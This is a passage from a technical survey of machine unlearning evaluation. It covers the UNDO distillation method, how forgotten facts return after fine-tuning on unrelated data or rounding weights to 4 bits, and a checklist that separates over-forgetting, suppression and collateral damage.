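With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or completes one pass through the pretraining data. A larger α slowed relearning but made this training take longer. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

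At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That saving is small compared with methods that take a few minutes. UNDO saves more on labelling, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it. When the records to delete are already known, as in most privacy requests, full retraining takes only somewhat more compute and produces an actual retrained model.

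UNDO was also less impressive on WMDP. It slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, on data equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

### Relearning from harmless data

Relearning tests usually fine-tune the model on forgotten material, so some of what it then recalls could be newly learned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this by checking for answers that no question in the fine-tuning data asked for. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could supply an author's full name from a birthplace and birth date. A retrained model could hardly guess an invented name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

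One experiment compared two sets of fine-tuning questions. The first set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, and the second covered only the full names of retained authors. Fine-tuning on the second set restored far more of the forgotten names, although only the first set contains them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored nothing, while the second brought the forgotten names back within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but the second set restored them completely.

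The loss on individual words suggests that this happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the repeated frame, "The full name of the author is", and had raised the loss on the names much less. Fine-tuning on other names restored the frame, and the old names came back with it. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget questions in many different ways before unlearning, the imbalance disappeared, and fine-tuning no longer brought the names back after 50 steps of unlearning.

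They also found a flaw in an earlier benchmark, BLUR: it gave larger datasets more training steps, which affected its conclusion that data on the same topic restores the most. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took its best score at any step, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry. That test measures word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the recovery may only be a return to fluent writing.

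Fine-tuning on unrelated data doesn't always restore forgotten knowledge. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their vision-language models on up to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the celebrities, forgetting held or even seemed to improve, but recognition of the retained people fell steadily. Fine-tuning on 1% of the forget data, roughly a dozen photographs, reduced the effect of one method, SLUG, by more than 80%. Mmunlearner's forgetting held until they used half the forget data or more.

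Fan and colleagues recommend testing both kinds of fine-tuning because methods rank differently under each. Without extra protection, NPO and related methods generally resisted retraining on hazardous text better than RMU did, but RMU resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better than NPO did when measured with multiple-choice questions.

Forgotten material can sometimes be recovered without any training. On a benchmark about books, rounding the weights of a model unlearned with NPO to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, raised its score on forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3. The same rounding had no effect on WMDP.

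### Reading the results together

One model can fail in several ways at once. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent left accuracy on forgotten images 52 points below the retrained model's, lowered test accuracy by seven points, and still allowed relearning in one epoch. The checklist below assumes that the tester has run the same tests on a retrained model. If there isn't one, comparable facts that the original model never learned can serve as a rough substitute.

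| Result | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten examples is well below the retrained model's | Over-forgetting |
| A membership attack labels far fewer forgotten examples as training data than it does for the retrained model | Over-forgetting |
| Residual knowledge is below 1 without any noise | Over-forgetting |
| Direct questions fail, but reworded, yes-or-no, two-step or picture questions succeed more often than after retraining | Suppression |
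| A linear probe recovers more than it does from the retrained model | Suppression |
| Forgotten material returns faster than the retrained model learns it, while other abilities survive | Suppression |
| Forgotten answers return after training on data that doesn't teach them, or after rounding the weights | Suppression |
| Accuracy on related facts or general tasks is below the retrained model's | Collateral damage |
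| The model refuses harmless questions or invents answers about other people more often than before | Collateral damage |
| The forget score is excellent, but the answers are gibberish | Collateral damage, with forgetting still unproven |
| CKA is outside the range of several retrained models | A difference from retraining that needs a probe or relearning test to interpret |
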